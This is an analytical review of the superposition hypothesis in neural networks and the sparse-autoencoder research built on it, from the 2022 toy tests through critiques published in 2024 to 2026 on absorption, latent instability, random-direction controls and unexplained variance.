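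Chan thought that superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity in real models. He admitted that he had no concrete demonstration of any other cause in those models, "or even a clear grasp of what such a demonstration may involve". If nobody knows what polysemanticity without superposition would look like in a trained model, then we can't infer much from a model's polysemantic neurons about how much superposition it has. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves presented superposition as one hypothesis about how networks represent features. They also listed the alternative hypothesis that random disturbances during training lead a network to store features redundantly, with polysemantic neurons as a by-product.

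None of the experiments above measured what share of polysemantic neurons each cause accounts for. Lecomte et al. called for research into how much performance a network would lose without polysemantic neurons, which would show how far they are avoidable. The relative importance of the causes still looked unsettled in 2026, when Shi and colleagues defined superposition by feature directions and how well they can be read back, because polysemantic neurons can also arise from rotation. To measure the shares, researchers would need to count the features in a layer of a trained network, using a method that does not fix the number in advance.

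## Sparse autoencoders turn the hypothesis into an assumption, 2022 to 2024

Arora and colleagues had used dictionary learning on word vectors. If superposition is right, the same method should also find the features of a language model. Researchers can record billions of the model's activation vectors and look for a long list of directions that can be combined, a few at a time, to give each vector.

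A layer of 512 neurons gives 512 numbers for each token, but the researcher wants the strengths of several thousand features. Many sets of strengths could produce the same 512 numbers, and a sparse autoencoder can choose among them only by assuming feature sparsity, meaning that nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Several groups settled on the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Most papers of the period call these entries "features", but this report uses "latents" because the other name makes it hard to ask whether they are features of the network being studied.

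In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this version:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x′ = Df + b

Here x is the layer's activation vector, and b is an offset that the autoencoder subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The encoder E takes one weighted sum of the activations for each latent, adds that latent's own offset from the list a, and sets negative results to zero. The result, f, lists how active each latent is. The decoder D contains one direction per latent, and x′ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimize

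L = |x − x′|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents, and λ sets its weight. Each direction in D must have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

For example, a layer's two neurons might represent three features: cat along (0.6, 0.8), car along (−0.6, 0.8) and dog along (0, −1). Cats and cars both raise neuron 2. An autoencoder with three latents and no offsets can use these three directions in its decoder. Its encoder can compute the cat latent as 5/6 of neuron 1 plus 5/8 of neuron 2, the car latent as −5/6 of neuron 1 plus 5/8 of neuron 2, and the dog latent as minus neuron 2. In the table, every feature that is present has strength 5.

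| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat latent | Car latent | Dog latent | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | (3, 4) |
| Car | −3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | (−3, 4) |
| Dog | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | (0, −5) |
| Cat and car | 0 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 | (0, 8) |
| Cat and dog | 3 | −1 | 1.9 | 0 | 1 | (1.1, 0.5) |

Neuron 2 has the same activation for a cat as for a car, but the latents distinguish them. The encoder's weights for "cat" are tilted from the cat direction away from the car direction, just enough that the "cat" latent is zero for a car. Bricken and colleagues found such tilts in their trained autoencoders. In the last row, the cat and dog directions interfere. They are nearly opposite and largely cancel, so the autoencoder gets both strengths wrong.

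The reconstruction error alone would not lead training to these directions, because a dictionary with one latent for each neuron's positive range and one for its negative range rebuilds every row exactly. But for a cat, that dictionary's activations total 3 + 4 = 7, while the cat latent's activation is 5, so the penalty is lower for the dictionary with a cat direction. For a cat and a car together, the neuron latents total 8 and the feature latents total 10, so the penalty is lower for the neuron dictionary. Training therefore finds the feature directions only if features mostly appear separately.

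The penalty also makes the autoencoder's activations consistently too low, which researchers call shrinkage. For example, when one latent should have the activation 5, the loss is smallest at 5 − λ/2.

Bricken and colleagues knew of stronger dictionary-learning algorithms but preferred the autoencoder because it could train on very large amounts of data and because it resembles the MLP layers of a language model. A much stronger algorithm might recover things from the activations that the language model itself can't use.

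### A test with known answers

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published the first test, which used artificial data, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They chose random directions to serve as features, twice as many as the space had dimensions, and built each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. To make the data more realistic, they made some features more common than others and some likely to occur together. They then trained autoencoders on the vectors and compared the latents with the true directions.

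The autoencoders recovered the directions almost completely for sparsity penalties spanning nearly a factor of ten and for dictionaries up to about eight times as large as the true number of features. This surprised the researchers a little, because the autoencoders might have found directions that were good for reconstruction but otherwise meaningless, as they did when the penalty was too low.

The true directions in a trained network are unknown, so the Conjecture researchers looked for signs of success that didn't require knowing them. In the toy data, latents that never activated appeared once the dictionary was too large, and the losses hardly changed over a range of penalties near the right one. Dictionaries of different sizes should also agree if they have found the true directions, since incorrect dictionaries can differ in many ways.

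This made the superposition hypothesis testable, because if a language model's activations are built like the toy data, they should show the same signs. The team tried the method on a six-layer language model, and the results differed enough from the toy results to need further experiments. They planned to find out which changes to the toy data would make them behave more like the language model. That was sensible, because the toy data were crude, but it meant blaming an auxiliary assumption about the data before anyone knew what was wrong. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication of the toy result, noted that the method had struggled on real models, although results in a later update looked promising for extremely small ones.

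### Readable latents in small language models

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights. They mostly studied the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to.

They scored the latents automatically. GPT-4 read passages on which a latent was active and wrote a description, and a language model used the description to predict the latent's activations on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, a latent for the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means its description failed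 to predict its activations.

On average, latents from early layers scored far higher than neurons, random directions, or the directions found by two standard methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the autoencoder was hardly better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues thought autoencoders might work less well there, or that the automatic scoring might fail to capture more complex features.

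Independent component analysis (ICA) is the most informative comparison for superposition because it finds no more directions than the space has dimensions. Where its components are as interpretable as the autoencoder's latents, the autoencoder's extra directions don't explain why its latents are interpretable. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so it is weak evidence for superposition that latents are more interpretable than its individual dimensions.

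Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect the model's output. They gave the model sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, which the model should complete with "Bob". They then changed "Bob" to "Vanessa", recorded the latents, and copied them one at a time into the run on the original sentence until the model's predictions resembled those for "Vanessa". This took fewer and smaller changes with latents than with PCA directions. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, so having many directions was not enough without sparsity. They concluded that their method made it possible to "resolve superposition in language models". The experiments support the narrower claim that the method finds directions which people can describe and which affect the output, but they did not test whether the layer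 had superposition.

### One layer, 512 neurons

Before publishing *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, Bricken and colleagues repeatedly tried to train networks without superposition. In the extreme case, they allowed only one neuron in a layer to be active at a time. This made superposition impossible, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explained this with a small calculation. Suppose four equally common features, A to D, each predict a different next token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and gives three tokens equal probability in the rest. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always gives two tokens equal probability, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favors the polysemantic neuron because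 its loss is lower.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that no architectural change would produce fully monosemantic language models. The calculation also gave the circuits program its own example of polysemantic neurons without superposition, in addition to the accidental kind that Lecomte et al. would describe. The team still thought MLP layers probably use superposition and turned to autoencoders.

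"Towards Monosemanticity" studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. The team recorded 8 billion activation vectors and trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on them, but focused on one with 4,096. Of these latents, 168 were never active on a sample of 100 million tokens, and the team excluded another 292 because they were very rarely active and odd in other ways. This left 3,636 latents, about seven for each neuron.

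One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so a researcher who studied only neurons would probably have missed the feature. A second transformer, trained on the same data from a different random start, yielded a latent whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the first latent.

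The team chose that example because it was easy to check. To assess typical latents, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, scored a random set of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn rated 412 sets of passages on a scale that went up to 14. The passages came from the whole range of activations, whereas the SoLU ratings had covered only the strongest.

| Measure | Latents | Neurons |
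|---|---|---|
| Median blind rating (maximum 14) | 12 | 0 |
| Accuracy of a language model at telling which tokens the unit makes more likely (chance is 50%) | 74% | 58% |
| Median correlation with the best match in the second transformer | 0.72 | 0.46 |

A score of 0 means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented. Jermyn was the only rater and worked on the project, but the gap is too large to be explained by that, and the other two measures don't depend on his judgment. Neel Nanda, who did not work on the project, trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and also found that a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable. But more than half of his latents were very rarely active and shared nearly the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret.

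Bricken and colleagues tested how much of the layer the latents captured by replacing its activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This harmed the model's predictions 21% as much as switching the layer off did, so they said the dictionary recovered 79% of the loss. Their largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. They advised caution about both figures, partly because the remaining loss might depend on a very large number of rare features.

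### Thirty-four million latents

It was unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial model. To test this, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share never active on a sample of 10 million tokens | Latents left |
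|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

In each case, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Even these very large dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

The latents the team described were often abstract. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to the bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. Another responded to mistakes in code, including division by zero and the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme programs, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. These are good reasons to think that the latents track something in Sonnet and don't just reflect which words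 occur together in the training text.

The team also compared latents with neurons. In a random sample of latents from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, wrote explanations and predicted activations for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, and did significantly better on the latents.

The best-known experiments used steering, which means fixing a latent at a chosen value while the model runs. When the Golden Gate Bridge latent was set to ten times its highest normal value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. When the code-error latent was set to three times its highest normal value, Sonnet reported an error in a correct program, and at a large negative value, it ignored a real bug. Templeton and colleagues called these results compelling evidence that their interpretations of the latents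 match how the model uses them.

Steering shows that a latent's direction affects later layers in the expected way, at least at extreme values, but it doesn't show how many features the layer has. Researchers had already made faces in images smile by adding a "smile" direction to a network's activations, without assuming superposition. Templeton and colleagues also tried directions computed by subtracting the activations on examples without a concept from those on examples with it. In most cases, these directions steered the model worse than latents did, but they used only a few examples for each and left open whether latents have a real advantage in practice.

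### What readable latents confirm

Superposition gave researchers a reason to expect that dictionary learning would find interpretable directions in language models. Dictionary learning did find them, though the search could have failed. Bricken and colleagues described standard dictionary methods as prone to serious overfitting, and the Conjecture team's first results on a language model didn't match the team's expectations.

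Bricken and colleagues said their results made them more confident that "some version" of both the superposition hypothesis and the linear representation hypothesis is true. They cited the number of interpretable latents, the way a latent's activation seemed to measure intensity or confidence, and the fact that its effects on the output mostly made sense. The effects are better evidence, because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, and nothing in that training makes a latent that responds to Arabic also make Arabic more likely as the next token.

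*Towards Monosemanticity* also discusses interference. The Arabic latent raises the probability of Arabic tokens and has small, apparently random effects on many others. The matching latent in the second transformer has similar effects on Arabic tokens but not on the rest, so the correlation between the two latents' effects is only 0.23. If directions overlap because a network has too few dimensions to keep them separate, each network should have its own accidental overlaps, and the comparison suggests that this is the case. Small random effects could also have other causes, such as incomplete training.

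However, the method can produce readable latents in a layer that has no superposition. Suppose two neurons represent only the hue of an object, and the hues form a circle from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. A researcher could describe each hue by the nearest of several evenly spaced directions. Four directions account for 82% of the squared length of the activations on average, eight for 95% and sixteen for 99%. Someone who inspected the sixteen would find one for orange, one for turquoise and so on, all readable, and might conclude that the layer stores sixteen features in two dimensions, even though it stores only hue and the researcher chose the number of directions.

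A larger dictionary would therefore improve the reconstruction whether or not a layer has superposition. The 3,636 active latents in a layer of 512 neurons can't be taken as the feature count that earlier work lacked, because the count changes with dictionary size. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, and they may be many features or pieces of a few. Bricken and colleagues suspected that there is an ideal set of features, which small dictionaries summarize, but they also allowed that features might form continuous families and that the "correct number of features" might not be well defined.

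Latents can be readable even when the dictionary is no larger than the layer. The smallest dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* had 512 latents for 512 neurons, including one for base64 text and a pair that alternated between capitalized words and underscores in variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. A sparse dictionary of this size could have found such features even if the layer had merely rotated them away from the neurons. Arora and colleagues had already found readable dictionary entries in word vectors in 2016, so by Lakatos's standard, finding more of them in language models was only partly a novel fact.

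Another doubt is that the latents might describe the text and not the network, picking up topics that the network does not use. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the transformer's weights and training an autoencoder on the result. Many of its latents responded to single words, and the team could not make sense of most of the others. They concluded that training creates structure beyond what is in the text, although *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported broadly similar quality scores for random and trained transformers.

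Latents that are readable, affect the output as expected and recur in a second network are good evidence that language models represent many properties as directions other than neurons. They are weaker evidence that there are more such features than dimensions, because some alternatives would also make these results likely. If a readable dictionary were certain with superposition and had a 50% chance without it, finding one would only double the odds in favor of superposition.

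It is also unclear whether a bad result would have counted against the theory. Bricken and colleagues trusted no measure of success more than human judgment, and said they were to some extent "wandering in the dark". If their latents had been unreadable, they would have had trouble telling whether the features did not exist or the autoencoder was poorly trained.

### From hypothesis to premise

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues, including Olah, still called superposition a "hypothesized phenomenon" and took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description. Near the end of the paper, however, they wrote that much of the research agenda now seemed to depend on "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", which AI companies were well equipped to solve. In the terms of 2020, the remaining work was to find the features,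 and whether they were the right units had become a secondary question.

Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a summary for a wider audience, described the result more cautiously, as evidence that there are better units of analysis than neurons. This claim is close to what the blind ratings had measured.

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues, the team that had put the most work into the superposition hypothesis, published a project that relied on it without claiming to have confirmed it. They introduced the linear representation and superposition hypotheses and wrote, "If one believes these hypotheses, the natural approach is to use" dictionary learning. In their list of limitations, they said they were fairly persuaded that features and superposition were a pragmatically useful theory, but that "it still isn't that tested". They added that many features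 might occupy several dimensions, and that even if the theory was true, they understood little about superposition.

The sparse autoencoder papers also used the word "feature" differently from *Zoom In*, to mean the units of the autoencoder. By that definition, every layer has features as soon as someone trains an autoencoder on it. The interesting question is whether the network also computes with those units, and the steering experiments were an attempt to answer it for a few of them.

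In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented superposition to general readers as part of the field's history in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. In his account, the team found that most neurons in language models were an incoherent mixture of words and concepts, "referred to this phenomenon as superposition", and quickly realized that the models probably contained billions of concepts. This applies the word to the polysemantic neurons themselves, the usage that Chan had objected to, and so builds the explanation into the name. Amodei called superposition a hypothesis only in a footnote, where he wrote that the team had been able to give a strong theoretical basis for believing it was "the right hypothesis to pursue". That basis was presumably the toy model, which took sparse features as given.

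Amodei also wrote that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had more than 33 million entries, but about 65% of them were never active in the test sample, and nobody had shown that the remaining 12 million or so were all features of the model. He added that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Templeton and colleagues also thought that their dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude too small, but they had no estimate of the true number and were not sure that counting features was the right way to think about it.

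These beliefs affect how researchers interpret a failure. If a model has a billion features and the dictionary has 34 million entries, they would expect missing concepts and poor reconstructions, and the remedy is a larger dictionary. Templeton and colleagues gave other reasons for imperfect results, including shrinkage and "cross-layer superposition", in which a feature is spread over several layers so that an autoencoder trained on one of them sees only a part. They had independent grounds for some of these explanations, such as shrinkage, which follows from the form of the penalty. But cross-layer superposition extends the hypothesis, and in 2024 they believed it was common without having a way to separate it out.

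## Results that did not fit and changes to the idea of a feature, 2024 to 2026

Shi and colleagues count five assumptions that researchers make when they look for superposed features with a sparse autoencoder: concepts are linear, each feature is a single direction, few features are active at a time, a feature belongs to one layer, and the activations determine which dictionary is the right one. From 2024 on, researchers published results that conflicted with one or another of these assumptions. They could respond to each result by blaming the autoencoder, changing what they meant by "feature", or doubting that the network has features in superposition. Nearly all the replies did one of the first two.

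### Days of the week on a circle

Joshua Engels and colleagues, whose experiments Shi and colleagues review, grouped latents with similar directions and found that some groups formed circles. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years each lay on a circle. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months. If every feature were a direction, a language model should instead have one direction for "Monday", another for "Tuesday" and so on.

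If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), each day is about 51 degrees (360/7) further round than the day before.

| Day | Angle from Monday | Reading along the Monday direction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 51° | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | 103° | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | 154° | −0.90 |

It makes more sense to treat the plane in which the days of the week form a circle as a single two-dimensional feature, "day of the week", than to treat each day as a separate direction. If distance along a direction measured how strongly a layer represents a concept, a layer representing Tuesday would also represent Monday at more than half strength. In the plane, going forward two days is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day.

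Engels and colleagues asked language models which day or month comes a given number of steps after another. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying only the circular part of the activations from one prompt to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer. They concluded that the circle is enough to carry the information, but they did not claim that the models calculate with it. GPT-2 also had clean circles but answered only 8 of 49 day prompts and 10 of 144 month prompts correctly, so a circle alone does not show that a model can use it.

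Researchers proposed that a feature can occupy several dimensions, so that planes and curved surfaces can overlap in a layer just as directions can. This alters the 2020 claim that features correspond to directions. Researchers could test the proposal, because if a feature is a curve, an autoencoder should cover it with many latents that each respond to one stretch of it, as in the earlier example of hues.

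In 2026, Usha Bhalla and colleagues found that the latents of five types of autoencoder split curves in Llama 3.1 8B into pieces. Each latent responded most to one part of a curve and less on either side. Adding latents explained more of a curve's variance until there were far more latents than dimensions that the curve occupied. In another 2026 report, Wes Gurnee and colleagues described a model that represents a running count of characters as positions on a curved surface, which the latents also split into pieces. The idea that features can be multidimensional did predict this splitting, although Bricken and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that features might form continuous families.

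Superposition could also explain the circles. Prieto and colleagues produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues had already arranged five one-dimensional features in a pentagon, and correlations could put the months in calendar order. A circle of months could therefore be twelve features in superposition or one two-dimensional feature with no superposition. The superposition hypothesis is a claim about how many features a layer has, and here the same geometry can be counted as one feature or twelve.

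If features can have many dimensions, researchers need a rule for when to stop adding dimensions. Without one, they could describe a whole layer as one feature with as many dimensions as the layer has. The two readings of the circle show that geometry alone doesn't provide this rule. Researchers also have to work out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents that had similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B this method failed to separate colors, days and temperatures, but statistics on which latents are active together did separate them.

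### Latents that divide, and latents that go silent

Bricken and colleagues had seen one latent become several as the dictionary grew, and hoped that larger dictionaries were revealing finer features. Makelov and colleagues showed that the training objective can cause such splitting by itself. They drew points in 100 dimensions from two round clusters, so the data had only two features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed entries still had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two entries, at every sparsity penalty weight up to about 7. In GPT-2, they found one yes-or-no property of word order spread over at least ten latents, most of which responded to separate groups of prompts that had nothing obvious in common.

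David Chanin and colleagues described a fault that is harder to notice. Suppose one feature marks words that begin with S and another marks the word "short", and that their directions are at right angles. The word "short" always activates both features. An autoencoder can use one latent for each, or it can point the second latent halfway between the two directions and switch the first one off for "short". Both options rebuild the activations perfectly, but the sparsity penalty depends on the total activation:

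| Word | Separate latents ("S", "short") | Total | Merged latents ("S", "short") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| "short" | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

A sparse autoencoder's sparsity penalty is lower when the latent for a particular word beginning with S also represents its first letter, and the general "S" latent stays inactive for that word. Someone who inspects the "S" latent will find that it responds only to words beginning with S, and won't see that it misses one. Chanin and colleagues called this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one.

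"A is for Absorption" found feature absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. A latent that was fairly good at finding words that begin with S stayed off for "short", and a latent tied to the token "short" was active in its place. Switching off that second latent cut the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. Removing the first-letter direction from the second latent eliminated the effect. This is strong evidence for absorption in one latent. Averaged over first letters, the absorption rate reached about 35% in some dictionaries. The tests covered only spelling, but absorption became more common as dictionaries grew, so the usual remedy of a larger dictionary makes this fault worse.

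In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues asked whether latents are unique, complete and atomic (having no smaller parts), as features are supposed to be. Adding latents from a larger dictionary that a small one lacked cut the small dictionary's error by about 10%, so it had been incomplete. They then trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. Using about four of its 2,304 entries for each direction, it explained 55% of the directions' variance. Many latents therefore look like combinations, probably because one latent for "German physicist" incurs a smaller penalty than separate latents for "German" and "physicist". But they decomposed only the directions and did not test whether GPT-2 uses the parts.

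One response to absorption was to train nested dictionaries, also called Matryoshka autoencoders. The first block of latents must reconstruct the activations alone, the first two blocks must do so together, and so on. If the first block contains the "S" latent but not the "short" latent, the "S" latent has to respond to "short" or the first block will make an error. This should reduce absorption, and it did. In SAEBench, a set of eight tests for autoencoders, absorption got worse for every type except the nested one when the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents.

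Nested dictionaries also came closest to the true features in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which tested dictionaries on activations generated from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Most of the features formed trees, in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is. Nested dictionaries did best despite rebuilding the activations poorly, though no type was perfect. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial features without any hierarchy, and nested dictionaries recovered at most 9% of them. So nesting helps if the features are nested, which nobody has established for language models. Nesting improved the dictionaries in the way its designers expected, but it doesn't answer Leask and colleagues' objection, because a dictionary with several levels still doesn't show which level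 contains the fundamental units.

In 2026 Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues split a network's weights, instead of its activations, into simple components. In a language model with about 67 million weights, they varied the number of available components from half to four times the usual number, and about 6,500 to 7,000 remained in use each time. In the two autoencoder-like methods they compared, the number in use followed the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. The stable count gives some support to the view that networks have natural units. But the components are pieces of weight matrices, so even if the result holds, these units are not features in the 2020 sense.

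### The same activations, different latents

If a layer contains a definite set of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find the same ones. In a small test, Leask and colleagues trained two autoencoders with 3,072 latents each from different random starting points, and 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. But Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn substantially different latents.

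In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each latent reappeared across training runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. Each was a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 latents, which keeps the 64 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A latent counted as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the latents reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in almost none. More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

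Part of the instability comes from the type of autoencoder. In the older type, which uses a sparsity penalty, less than 1% of latents were unstable. But with about 60 latents active at a time, it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

The unstable latents were active less often than the stable ones and mostly responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions only slightly. Gerasimov and colleagues proposed that these latents share a lower-dimensional region of activation space, which each run divides up differently. In a plane, for instance, countless pairs of directions can describe the same points, so two runs may learn the same plane but entirely different directions within it.

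Their proposal predicted a new regularity, which held up in several tests that could have contradicted it. In one, they generated data from 100 features in 32 dimensions and put 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the subspace of the unstable latents from one run described the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those runs' own subspaces did. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a theoretical paper, states the more general expectation that the starting point should matter less for agreement on subspaces than for agreement on single directions.

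The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the artificial example suggests. The unstable latents filled the equivalent of 59 to 65% of the layer's dimensions, and a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length in a subspace of that size. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have shown one way instability can arise, not that every unstable latent arises that way.

Like the circles, this reply shifts the idea of a feature from a single direction to a subspace. If only the subspace is reproducible, the individual directions in it are not units of the network, and a description of one such latent applies only to the run that produced it. The original claim still holds for the stable half of the dictionary.

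### Scores that random directions can match

If latents from a randomly initialized transformer are about as readable as those from a trained one, readability is poor evidence that a network has learned the features. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2, and the stability of latents across seeds revealed a difference that readability missed. Latents from the random network could still get high scores for their written descriptions, but very few reappeared across seeds, whereas the trained network kept a large stable set.

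Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested autoencoders on a problem with known answers. They trained the autoencoders on a transformer that had learned chess from lists of moves, then used the resulting dictionaries to reconstruct the state of the board. The best dictionaries scored 0.85, and dictionaries from a random transformer scored 0.01. This is good evidence that autoencoders can recover something a network has learned. Linear probes scored 0.98, though, so the dictionaries had missed some of the information.

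Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, they fixed the latents' directions at their random starting values. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. They mainly used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for the accuracy of their descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When a single latent had to detect a concept, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72. On a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

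The result is less extreme than "random directions work as well" suggests. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, so this version could still learn a great deal. The version with completely fixed directions is the stricter control, and it did worse. With one type of autoencoder, it explained 58% of the variance, against 85% for full training. On the editing test it scored between 0.57 and 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74. But it matched full training at detecting concepts with one latent in at least one setting (0.70 each), perhaps because some of 73,728 random directions will line up with almost any concept.

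How well the controls perform also depends on the task. Makelov and colleagues studied a GPT-2 task whose mechanism earlier research had described, and found that autoencoders with fixed random directions were much worse than trained ones at controlling the model's answers.

Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of the evaluation methods, not a verdict against autoencoders. The results still matter for the theory of superposition, because readability scores were part of the evidence that made researchers more confident in it. If an autoencoder can get almost the same score with directions that stay near their random starting points, the score gives little support to the claim that the trained directions are the network's own features.

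### What the dictionaries leave out

Templeton and colleagues had left up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations unexplained. If the only reason was that their dictionaries were too small, larger ones should keep reducing the error. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that the error did fall as dictionaries grew, but seemed to approach a floor above zero. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to a published set of dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. With d latents, the unexplained share of the variance is

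0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

The formula gives 31% for 16,384 latents, 22% for a million, and 19% for a billion. Growing the dictionary from a million latents to a billion would lower the figure by only three percentage points. The formula may not hold so far beyond the sizes anyone has trained, but it makes it unlikely that missing features explain all of the error.

Engels and colleagues also found that the error left by sparse dictionaries has structure. A linear regression on the activations explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the error's size, depending on the dictionary, but predicted its direction less well. Larger dictionaries tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. The researchers proposed that activations consist of a sparse sum of features plus a dense component that involves many dimensions at once. If so, a sparse dictionary would leave out part of the dense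 component even with perfect training.

This explanation fits the results, but so far it has mostly been fitted to them after the fact. The dense component is largely what remains after subtracting the parts that have another explanation, and its estimated size depends on an assumption about which errors the autoencoder introduces. The explanation would also limit the claim that features are the units of the network to the sparse part of the activations, much as mathematicians in Lakatos's example restricted Euler's formula to "normal" solids. The restriction may be correct, but researchers need a way to identify the sparse part without defining it as whatever an autoencoder can reconstruct.

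The share of variance that autoencoders leave unexplained does not show how much the missing part matters for behavior, because a small part of an activation can have a large effect. In a 2026 report that Shi and colleagues describe, Gurnee and colleagues isolated a part of a model's concept representations that strongly influences its choice of words but accounts for only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping this part between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. An unexplained fifth of the variance could therefore be harmless or essential. In one study of how latents combine to produce behavior, Samuel Marks and colleagues found that removing the error that autoencoders left in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

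### Losing to simpler methods

If latents were the model's own units, one might expect them to be good for detecting and changing what the model represents. The steering experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet had left open whether latents do this better than simpler directions. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared the methods on 500 concepts. They gave each steered output a combined score from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently.

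| Way of making the model express a concept | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Asking for it in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small change to the activations | 0.543 |
| Adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Adding a latent's direction | 0.165 |

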